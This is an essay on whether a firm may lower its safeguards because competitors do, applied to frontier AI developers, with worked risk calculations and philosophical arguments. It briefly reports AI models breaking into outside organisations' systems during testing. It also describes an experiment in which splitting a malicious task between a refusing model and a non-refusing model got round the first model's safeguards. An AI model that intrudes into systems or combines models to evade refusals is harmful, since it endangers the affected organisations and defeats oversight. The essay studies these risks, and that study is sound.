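# Whether a firm may accept a risk merely because its competitors impose it

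## The question, the two answers and the terms

Firms that make dangerous products often compete with firms that make the same products less carefully. Being careful takes time and money, and if customers can get the riskier version from a competitor, a careful firm may start to wonder whether its care protects anyone. The ethical question is whether the competitor's conduct changes what the careful firm may do. In 2026 this became a practical question for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

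Suppose firm A has finished a program that finds weaknesses in computer systems. A hospital could use it to repair its own network, and a criminal could use it to break into that network. A's engineers are building filters to block criminal use. Such filters are safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance that a technology is misused, is stolen or causes an accident. The engineers need three more months, and A will not sell the program until they finish. In the second week, firm B starts selling an equally good program without filters, and A's customers begin to leave. A's managers had judged that selling without filters was too dangerous to strangers, and A's program has not changed since. May they now sell it without filters because B does?

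Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made something like A's first decision in 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, its chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company had its Mythos models in February and let only a small group of partners in cyber defence use them until June, when stronger safeguards were in place. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. A firm with a lead faces the easier of A's two decisions, because nobody else is selling an equal product yet. By October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If another developer offers a near-equal model with weaker safeguards, the leading firm faces A's second decision instead.

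### The two answers

One answer is the own-standard principle, under which a firm may take a risk only if the risk meets a standard that does not drop because others fall below it. The standard is the firm's "own" in that the firm does not borrow it from competitors, but the firm may not pick whichever standard it finds comfortable. The standard may come from law, engineering or morality, and it need not demand zero risk. A defender of the principle can take benefits into account, and so tolerate a side effect in a cancer drug but not in a face cream.

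The other answer is matching, in which a firm sets its precautions at the level of its least cautious serious rival. "Serious" excludes a hobbyist with a dozen users. In a careful version, A may lower its precautions only as far as B's, only for a product that B's really equals, and must raise them again if B does. Defenders use the least cautious rival as the standard because criminals will go to that firm. Once B sells without filters, they argue, A's filters send criminals to B without preventing any harm.

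Let *r* be the risk of A's release and *t* the highest risk the standard allows. Under the own-standard principle, A may release only if *r* ≤ *t*, and B's conduct can change *r* but not *t*. Under matching, A may reduce its precautions to those of its least cautious serious rival, regardless of the resulting *r*.

Much of the dispute is about the word "merely". Under the own-standard principle, A may not treat B's release as a sufficient reason by itself, but it may still take into account what it learns from B. If B's program has been on sale for half a year and criminals have done little with it, A has evidence that it overrated the danger. If B's customers are attacking hospitals, the hospitals need A's program for their defence more than before, and the benefits of releasing it have grown. In either case, A may end up releasing early without changing its standard. When A learns nothing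 new from B's conduct about how dangerous or useful the program is, matching still lets A release, but the own-standard principle does not.

B's release also changes how much A's release would add to the existing danger. The hardest question between the two sides is whether that should count as a change in *r*, and stating it requires defining some terms.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk, baseline, risk imposition

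Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a firm's product or activity, regardless of what others do. A charcoal grill on a wooden balcony has some chance of setting the house on fire over a summer, and that chance is no lower because the neighbours have grills too.

Marginal risk is how much an act changes the chance of harm, measured against a stated baseline. Suppose a tenant's housemate always leaves the back door unlocked, which puts the chance of a burglary this year at 10%. If the tenant also leaves the front door unlocked, the chance rises to 11%, so his marginal risk is one percentage point.

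The baseline is the situation against which a risk is measured. A shopper who sees "30% less sugar" on a pot of yoghurt learns little unless she knows what the yoghurt is being compared with. The tenant's baseline was a house whose back door was already open. If the baseline had been a house with both doors locked, the chance of a burglary might have been 2%, and unlocking the front door might have raised it to 10%, an increase of eight percentage points instead of one.

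Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on every pedestrian he passed.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats marginal risk as a generally sensible measure when the baseline is, for instance, a person with no access to any AI model. It is warier of a newer practice in which companies use their competitors' models as the baseline. In the example of the two doors, A might adopt the rule "we add no more than one percentage point", which keeps *t* fixed. But if the baseline includes B's product, each cut in B's precautions reduces the risk A adds, so A can cut its own precautions without changing the rule. A firm that means to keep its own standard therefore has to fix the baseline as well,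 or it will in effect be matching its competitors.

### Five reasons inside "the others do it"

A's managers might say "the others do it" and mean any of five things, each with its own burden of proof.

- *The harm would happen anyway.* This is the no-difference argument, the claim that an act is permissible because the harm would occur without it. They would have to prove that the same harm would follow if A held back, and that this excuses A's part in it.
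- *Better we than they.* They would have to prove that A is safer than whoever would take its place, and that A displaces that rival instead of adding a second source of danger.
- *We cannot survive otherwise.* They would have to prove that waiting would ruin A, as opposed to costing it some sales, and that A's survival is worth the risk to people who have no stake in it.
- *It is unfair that only we bear the cost.* They would have to prove that A may repair an unfairness between competitors at the expense of third parties.
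- *This is the accepted practice of the trade.* They would have to prove that the practice is good enough, and not only common.

Managers tend to use several of these reasons at once, but the first two conflict, because if A's release makes no difference, it cannot also make things better. A firm may still hold both about different harms if it says which reason applies to which harm. For example, it might argue that its release makes no difference to crime but is a better influence on the industry.

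Versions of all five reasons appear in the argument about AI. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads an earlier essay of Amodei's as saying "flat out that others will go ahead regardless", the factual half of the first reason. In The Week's press digest *Anthropic*, the journalist Jasmine Sun attributes the second reason to Amodei, as a conviction that human survival depends on his company building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human intellect) before less responsible competitors do. Amodei himself rejects a very similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His "race to the top" is supposed to work by example, with job candidates and customers rewarding careful firms and other firms copying them. But he also writes in that essay that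 "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he accepts the second reason when the rival is an authoritarian state. Even then, that reason can stop applying. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, imagines joining the wartime atomic bomb project to stop Hitler, and says he would want to quit once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb.

There is a little evidence on whether a firm can survive a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening after it announced a delay in November 2026. One morning's trading about a delay of weeks is weak evidence of what a year's restraint would do, but it counts against the assumption that any pause is fatal. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, gives the fairness reason in a statement on superintelligence. It says that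 it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it wants shared standards so that caution stops being a handicap. That is an argument for common rules, but it does not by itself permit the cautious firm to stop being cautious in the meantime.

The fifth reason has a legal counterpart. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants AI companies to answer for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Which harms they would answer for depends largely on whether "reasonable" means anything more than "usual".

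### Why AI companies face the question now

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A model is a program that the company trains on very large amounts of data until it can write text and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Most such developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules that match safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In a 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei compared Anthropic's framework to the biosafety levels that rank pathogens by how dangerous they are. Level two on Anthropic's scale meant powerful systems whose risks were comparable to those of other technologies. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the comparison still conveys the idea that more dangerous systems require stricter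 safeguards.

The danger to outsiders is no longer only a forecast. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Several of the break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, so a firm can impose risk on strangers before it sells anything. The question about A and B therefore applies to training and testing as much as to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants every frontier company to act as if the worst of these incidents, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, had happened to itself. He is using a rival's conduct as evidence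 for more precaution.

Meanwhile, waiting has become a greater competitive disadvantage. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. Eleven days later, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and, separately, had moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay significant given the competition. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. The timing shows that competitors keep releasing models while a firm waits, but not that OpenAI had taken a risk that Anthropic refused. OpenAI adds that it often makes safety decisions without knowing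 whether other developers work to comparable standards, so even a firm willing to match its competitors' standards would be unsure what they are.

### Who holds which view

Statements by companies and their leaders come close to one answer or the other but do not fully express it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic held back new models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This resembles the own-standard principle, since Amodei judges the safeguards by what the models require and mentions no competitor, but it leaves open whether Anthropic would keep to that standard after a competitor's release. Johnson also takes Amodei to suggest that Anthropic will not stand by while others pass it, which would lean towards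 matching. However, this is Johnson's paraphrase, and the words he quotes in support are Amodei's denial about rushing.

KTVU quotes Amodei as saying that the training delay was meant to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If he meant higher than Anthropic's past practice, the standard can only rise, but if he meant higher than its competitors' standards, Anthropic could relax its own as they relaxed theirs, as long as it stayed slightly safer than they were.

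Two other statements set limits that do not depend on rivals. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. Both appear to be real commitments, but they concern the extreme case. A company could keep either one and still release a particular model three months too early because a rival had done so. Mowshowitz says he can find no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe AI is possible, or of how Amodei would notice if it were not.

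Matching is clearest in company rules. GovAI reports that some safety frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, on the ground that total risk would hardly rise. A's managers are asking about this move, though the frameworks only permit it and don't commit a developer to always following the lowest standard. The reverse is a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise to take a precaution if rivals do the same or are far behind.

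Amodei's broadest claim for Anthropic fits neither answer. He argues that a company run like Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. That compares the company with a world that contains all the other developers, so a firm could pass the test while imposing a very large absolute risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks that Anthropic's standard is far too low. If he is right, holding it steady would technically satisfy the own-standard principle but still leave people exposed to a risk that nobody should impose. Defenders of the principle must therefore also say how high the standard should be.

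### The order of judgement

A director, regulator or court judging A's decision does best to order the questions so that early answers narrow the later questions.

1. Estimate what A's release would add, and name the baseline. If it would add a lot, the no-difference argument fails on the facts.
2. If it would add little, ask whether that excuses A, or whether taking part in a harm is wrong even when the harm was coming anyway.
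3. Ask what A owes the people it exposes, who have agreed to nothing and may have claims on A that B's conduct cannot cancel.
4. Work out how rivals will respond. If firm C is waiting to see what A does, the first estimate was too low, and the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its precautions because the others have lowered theirs.
5. Only then weigh the case for staying in the race, since a judge cannot tell whether A's survival is worth the price before knowing the price.
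6. Write the answer down as a rule, with the evidence that would change it, before the next competitor's release puts the managers under the same pressure again.

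## Estimating how much risk one firm adds when rivals already pose it

If B already sells a dangerous product, A's managers may expect their own to add little danger. Whether they are right depends on whether the danger comes from accidents or crimes. An accident at B does nothing to prevent one at A, so A's product adds its own risk of accidents. But a criminal may need only one unguarded program, and may have no use for A's if he already has B's.

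### Accidents at two firms

Suppose each firm tests its program on its own machines, and the program might get loose and shut down a regional power grid. B's chance of causing a shutdown within a year, *b*, is 10%. A's chance, *a*, is 1% while its engineers watch every test, and 3% if they stop watching to save time. If the accidents are independent, the grid survives the year only when neither program brings it down, so the chance of a shutdown is

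1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With A at 1%, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. With A at 3%, it is 12.7%. A's increase of two percentage points raises the total by 1.8, so B's 10% risk offsets only a tenth of what A adds. In general, if B's risk is *b*, it offsets a share *b* of A's increase. B would have to run a 50% chance of a shutdown to offset half of it.

Even the missing tenth appears only because the formula gives the chance of at least one shutdown, so a year in which both firms cause one counts the same as a year with a single shutdown. That makes sense for a harm that can happen only once, such as the death of everyone. But two grid failures are usually worse than one, and if A's managers count every accident instead, their whole increase remains.

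| How the accidents relate | Total with A at 1% | Total with A at 3% | What A's lapse adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own damage (expected number per year) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Independent, and only the first matters | 10.9% | 12.7% | 1.8 points |
| A's program gets loose only when B's does too | 10% | 10% | nothing |

The last row would apply if both firms had copied the same hidden flaw. AI developers use similar methods, so their failures could plausibly overlap somewhat. But A's risk rises in this example because its own engineers have stopped watching the tests, and nothing makes that lapse coincide with B's accidents. A shared flaw might explain part of A's original 1%, but little if any of the two percentage points A is considering adding.

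Two dangerous programs can also be worse than the formula suggests. In GovAI's example, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second such model could double the probability (the formula gives 1.99%). If several models escaped, they might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, which the formula leaves out because it assumes accidents are independent.

Most accidents with AI products are smaller and more frequent than the loss of a grid. A model may give a user bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt. Such cases increase with the number of users. If one user in 100,000 is seriously harmed each year, there will be 100 cases a year among B's ten million users and another 50 among five million new users at A. In estimating the harm it adds, A can subtract only the cases among customers it draws away from B, because B's product would have exposed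 them to the risk anyway.

### Three developers at 80%

Under this formula, a reckless firm's marginal risk is low when its rivals are reckless too. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two of them, it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points while running an absolute risk of 80%.

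The 3.2 points correctly measure how much the risk would fall if one developer stopped and the other two carried on, but they are a poor guide to who is responsible for the 99.2%. If each developer reports 3.2 points, the reports add up to 9.6 and leave 89.6 points unassigned, although the whole danger would vanish if all three stopped. If the developers had started one after another, the first would have added 80 points, the second 16 and the third 3.2, though all three did the same thing. Game theorists sometimes divide a joint total by averaging what each participant adds over every possible order of arrival (the Shapley value), which would assign each developer about 33 points. This divides the total more fairly, but it doesn't measure how much the risk would fall if one developer withdrew.

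Each developer adds so little risk here only because the other two are reckless. If those two cut their risks to 10% each, the third, with its own risk unchanged, would add 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 64.8 percentage points, about twenty times as much as before.

An extra 3.2 percentage points of risk is substantial when the harm is this large, even if it looks negligible next to the 96% that was already there. If one developer stops, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe rises from 0.8% to 4%, five times as high. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, 3.2 points amount to 256 million expected deaths.

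### Crimes, where the attacker can switch products

A's managers have a better argument when the danger comes from criminals. Suppose 100 people would like to use a program like A's to attack hospitals, and one in ten of those who get an unguarded program succeeds. Eighty of them know of B's program and can use it, so while A's filters work, the expected number of successful attacks is eight. If A removes its filters, the other twenty can use A's program, and the expected number rises to ten, a quarter more than with B's program alone.

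The increase in risk depends heavily on the share who can already use B's program. If 95 out of 100 can, removing A's filters raises successful attacks by about 5%, and if only 50 can, attacks double. A would also have to know how well its own filters work before it could say how much risk removing them would add. If they stop only half of the twenty, nine attacks succeed with the filters in place and ten without them.

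For A's addition to be zero, GovAI finds that at least three conditions must hold, even if the two products are equally capable.

- *Awareness.* The attackers must know about the rival's unguarded product. GovAI calls this questionable, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. Attackers may also pick a famous product over a more dangerous one that they have never heard of.
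- *Low switching costs.* They must be able to move to the rival's product with little trouble. GovAI thinks that this is usually true but not always. An attacker who is used to a model on a company's servers may struggle with one that he has to install and run on his own machines.
- *No complementarity.* Having both products must give the attackers no more than having one. GovAI considers this unlikely, because models differ in what they do well.

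The first two conditions determine how many of the 100 attackers are in the group of 80. The third can also increase the danger from that group. If access to both unguarded programs raises their success rate from 10% to 12%, the 80 carry out 9.6 successful attacks instead of 8, and the other 20 add 2. The total is 11.6, which is 45% more than the original 8.

The main experiment on complementarity is in Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They noted that many malicious tasks consist of a hard part that looks innocent and an easy part that looks malicious, so they gave the hard part to a capable model that refuses malicious requests and the easy part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. One task was to write working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of the time, nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B,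 an openly available one, usually lacked the skill. Neither succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts alone, but together they succeeded in 43%.

This was the largest gain among the pairs in that test, and one pair did no better than its weaker member alone. Jones and his co-authors say the main limitation is that they used one language model to generate the tasks and another to judge the results. Still, a lenient judge is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

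In the experiment, the capable model kept its safeguards throughout, and the attacker never had to get around them. So B's unguarded program can make A's guarded one more dangerous than it would be without B. A's managers assume the opposite when they treat B's release as a reason to relax. They could reply that filters with such a gap are not worth three months' delay. That would be a reason to build better filters or restrict who can buy the program, and just as good a reason if B did not exist.

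GovAI relied on this experiment in 2025 when it judged the third condition unlikely to hold, but the experiment paired a guarded model with an unguarded one, while GovAI's condition concerns two unguarded ones. The models tested are also long out of date. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow because success rates mostly rose as either model got stronger. A narrowing gap between developers tends to reduce the problem. If GLM-5.3 is as close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws as Anthropic said in October 2026, an attacker who has one of them gains less from the other, at least for that kind of work. The attacker can still gain from combining them where their strengths differ.

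### What A has to know about B

So far the example assumes that A knows B's program is equally capable and unguarded. In practice A would have to find this out, and B has no reason to help. GovAI divides the assessment into three steps and describes how each can go wrong.

The first step is to determine whether the rival's model has reached the dangerous level of capability. A firm can easily overestimate a rival's model, because published test results may come from methods the firm does not use, and press releases may be exaggerated. Developers have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

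The second step is to determine whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker. A firm can easily underrate them. B may keep some measures secret so that criminals cannot plan around them. It might also check customers' identities, or watch accounts and close those that look criminal, and these measures would not show in the program's answers. Two firms may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. GovAI adds that companies appear to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards.

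The third step is to show that the total risk would not rise meaningfully if the firm lowered its own safeguards. The firm has to decide how large an increase counts as meaningful, and then which safeguards it can cut and by how much. It has to do this separately for crimes, accidents and loss of control, since a cut that adds little to one risk may add a lot to another.

If A overrates B's capability or underrates B's safeguards, cutting A's own safeguards will look safer than it is. GovAI expects companies to be biased in this direction, as they may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', particularly when competition is intense. Companies have occasionally tested one another's models, which would help with the first two steps, but A can't learn from occasional tests what B is selling this month.

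A's managers can include their uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose they are 80% sure that B's program is as capable as their own and, independently, 80% sure that it is unguarded. There is then a 64% chance that both beliefs are true, in which case removing A's filters adds two successful attacks, as before. Suppose also that if either belief is false, B's program doesn't help criminals, and removing A's filters adds all ten attacks. The expected addition is 0.64 × 2 + 0.36 × 10, or about 4.9 attacks, more than double the estimate that treats both beliefs as certain.

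### The baseline and the sum of small steps

A also has to decide what to compare its release with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already on the market. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

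The choice matters most over a series of releases. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 2% in 2023, and that it depends on the most capable program an attacker can get. Five firms each release two programs a year. Every program is slightly more capable than the last and raises the chance by one percentage point. All five firms follow the rule that no release may add more than one point.

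Against a post-AI baseline, all ten releases of the first year pass, and the chance of an attack reaches 12%. After three years it is 32%, though no firm has broken the rule. Alaga and Chen warn of this situation, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. GovAI calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic. Against a pre-AI baseline, the second release already fails, because on its own it would put the chance two points above the 2023 level.

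A single firm can also exploit the moving baseline. If A releases a program that adds four points of risk, it fails the test. But if A releases the same abilities in four versions a month apart, each version is measured against a baseline that includes the previous one, so each adds only one point and all four pass. Limiting the risk each release adds therefore doesn't limit how quickly risk accumulates. Even if each firm's rate were limited, the total could grow faster with every firm that joined.

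Stating the limit as a percentage of the existing risk is worse still. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using absolute increases, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A rule of "no more than 5% above the present risk" would let A add 0.1 percentage points when the existing risk is 2% and 2 points when it is 40%, so A could add more risk the higher the risk already is.

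*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the question of whether the baseline should include systems that competitors have not released yet. If it does, two firms could each justify a reckless release by predicting that the other will make one.

A pre-AI baseline catches a series of ever more capable programs, but it misses the combined risk from many separate hazards. If ten firms each run an independent 1% chance of an accident, each adds less than one percentage point to the risk in the world of 2023 and passes, yet the chance that at least one has an accident is almost 10%. Somebody has to add up these risks, which is why Alaga and Chen's third recommendation matters more than the choice of label. They want developers to name their baseline, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

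The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that a baseline fixed in 2023 could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to maintain it without shared standards. It also acknowledges that small increases in risk can compound, which it calls "risk creep". Its objections concern the burden on cautious developers, and they don't show that comparing with 2023 measures the risk wrongly.

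Another of its objections is that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which distorts measurement. If a printed handbook published in 2025 teaches everyone a certain attack, a model that teaches the same attack in 2026 adds little risk, but a firm that compared with 2023 would attribute the whole increase in risk to the model. A firm can meet this objection without including its competitors' products in the baseline by comparing its release with the present world minus modern AI systems. That baseline includes the handbook but not B's program.

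How to estimate the risk one firm adds was still an open question in April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. When firms use different baselines, nobody can add their reports together, and the total risk may rise without anyone noticing.

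### The case for measuring at the margin

The first advantage of marginal risk is that a firm can often measure it when it cannot measure absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, and their probability depends on circumstances that no test reproduces. A's engineers cannot say whether the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% or 5%, but they can give one group of volunteers the program and another group ordinary search engines, and then compare how far each gets with a simulated attack. GovAI likewise says that relative risk allows meaningful comparisons even where absolute probabilities are uncertain.

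Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, defend comparison on similar grounds for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. To evaluate either one by itself, an organisation needs to know the right answers, which may be expensive, slow or impossible to obtain, so it makes sense to compare the new system with the old. Because the new system replaces the old process, total risk does not rise if the new system is no worse. But B's program stays on sale after A releases its own, so A's program can be no worse than B's and still double the number of accidents.

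Estimating marginal risk also helps a firm avoid safeguards that protect almost nobody. If 99 of the 100 attackers could use B's program as easily as A's, three months of work on filters would prevent a tenth of one successful attack, and the hospitals would go without the program in the meantime. A might protect them better by giving it to them early and spending the engineers' time on their defences. A supporter of the own-standard principle can accept this if the numbers are right, but the earlier calculations give reason to doubt that a firm can often know that the figure is 99 and not 80.

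Biological research is a comparable case. GovAI notes that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the risk from one more laboratory relatively low, but they are less likely to accept the new risks of a novel pathogen. Unlike AI developers, these laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

The older safety-critical industries mostly set limits that do not depend on competitors. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a failure that prevents an American aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits do not cap total risk, since doubling the flight-hours doubles the expected failures. But each operator has a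 number to meet, whereas AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for the probability of harm. A firm without such a number is more likely to judge its risk by comparing itself with rivals.

Defenders of comparison can point to French public transport, where the law requires it. Under the principle called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent") or GAMAB ("at least as good"), a new metro or tram line must be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable systems. The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, describes the aim as non-regression, meaning that safety must not fall below the level already reached. Designers must also account for what engineers have learned since the older system was built.

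The handbook forbids a calculation that resembles the argument "better we than they". A new metro draws people out of their cars, and car travel is more dangerous, so a designer could use the lives saved on the roads to justify building a less safe metro. STRMTG does not allow this, even if the gain to passengers is real, on the ground that it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems.

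STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) applies the principle to automated road vehicles. A designer may use an existing system as the reference only where no regulation or recognised technical standard applies. The reference must have at least two years of operation and a good safety record, so a new system cannot open merely because it is equivalent to an unsafe one. The designer must understand the reference system thoroughly, identify every difference between the two and show that none of them reduces safety. An approved outside body checks the choice of reference.

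B's program would fail these tests. It has been on sale for weeks, A knows it only from the outside, and A's managers want to use it as their reference because it lacks the filters they consider necessary.

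## Whether it matters that the harm would happen anyway

Suppose A's managers have estimated carefully how much harm their release would add, and the answer is zero. All 100 of the people who want to attack hospitals already have B's program. Ten of them will succeed this year, and ten will still succeed if A removes its filters. The managers can then state the no-difference argument like this:

1. The same people will suffer the same harm whether or not A releases its program without filters.
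2. A harm can make the release wrong only if there would have been less of it without the release.
3. Nothing else counts against the release.
4. Therefore A may release.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover's first example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. A hired killer could say the same, and few people would accept the excuse. Yet Glover thinks that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find the argument very hard to answer.

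### Harms that divide and harms with a threshold

Glover tests the first premise with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes the lunch of one of its hundred unarmed villagers. A week later the bandits want to do it again, but some have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, but each bandit is convinced that he has harmed no one.

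Glover proposes a principle of divisibility to block this reasoning. Under this principle, if a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it, not zero. The principle covers harms that come in degrees, such as hunger, or a power cut that lasts a hundredth of a second longer because I left my heater on, but not harms with a sharp threshold. For example, a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins outright with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't carry him over the threshold doesn't change the result.

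A's managers therefore have to know which kind of harm they are dealing with. Suppose forty unguarded programs already send fake invoices to hospitals, and each takes up a few minutes of staff time a day. A forty-first would take up a few more minutes, and the managers can't count that as zero just because nobody will notice it, so the first premise is false in this case. But if the first successful break-in shuts down a hospital's whole network for a week, a second break-in on the same day may add no harm, and then the first premise would be true.

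Glover makes one exception to his principle. If I am the only person in the country who ignores an appeal to save electricity, and the lost fractions of a second never add up to anything noticeable, he is inclined to say that I have done no harm. A firm with forty reckless competitors can't use that exception, because it is not the only one imposing the risk.

### A small chance of tipping the balance

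Even if there is a threshold, a firm seldom knows how close it is. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers whether buying one chicken affects how many suffer on factory farms. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases then make no difference, but a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group of customers just large enough to trigger another order, which causes 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for every chicken sold. Kagan concludes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, should condemn the purchase if that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal.

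The same calculation applies to A. Suppose a region's hospitals share one emergency team, which will be overwhelmed once a certain number of unguarded programs are on sale, and fifty patients will then die. Nobody knows the number, but it is equally likely to be anything from two to eleven. B's program is the first on sale and A's would be the second. A's release will most likely change nothing, but it has a 1 in 10 chance of killing fifty people, an expected loss of five lives. Managers who say "it probably makes no difference" have not shown that the first premise is true.

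Kagan admits that this reasoning fails when the agent has exact knowledge. If reliable informants tell the shopper that 66 others will buy chickens today, and she knows that orders rise only at multiples of 25, her purchase will be the 67th and will harm no bird. Kagan then sees no consequentialist objection to the purchase, apart from its influence on other people. A firm that knew it would add no harm could use the same excuse.

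Other philosophers doubt that the calculation works even when the agent is uncertain. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences that Kagan and others make. One reason for doubt is that real suppliers keep some slack. A butcher who routinely throws away unsold birds may not react to a single purchase, so the shopper's chance of triggering an order could be far below 1 in 25. Criminals who already have forty programs to choose from may also be indifferent to a forty-first. A's managers can't assume either that their expected harm is zero or that it equals an average share of the total.

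A second dispute concerns harms that seem to have no trigger. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. He argues that such a case is impossible. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all are on. His answer must therefore change at some switch, and he must feel a difference there. Julia Nefsky replied that this does not follow, because "pain" has no sharp boundary and a person asked the same question a thousand times will change his answer somewhere even if no two neighbouring states feel different. Her *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* has since posed a dilemma for the expected-effects approach to personal greenhouse gas emissions.

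Nefsky proposes that an act can help to prevent a harm without making a difference to it, provided that the outcome is still open and could depend partly on how many people act that way. On this view, A's restraint can help as long as enough other firms might still hold back to keep the hospitals safe. Once every attacker has a copy of B's program and nobody can take those copies back, restraint can no longer help with that danger.

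### Two killers and a thousand torturers

People often answer the second premise by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover reports an objection from the philosopher David Lyons that the answer depends on how we describe the act. "What if every firm sold unguarded programs?" sounds alarming, but the managers will describe their act as "selling an unguarded program when an equal one is already on sale to every attacker", and if every firm did only that, no extra hospital would suffer. The more fully we describe the circumstances, the closer the question comes to "what happens if A does it?" Leaving the circumstances out is risky too. Glover's example is a state that disarms because it would be good if all states did, and is then destroyed by its armed neighbours.

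In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) attacks the second premise more directly. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shot makes a difference given the other. If an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes, neither killer has done wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

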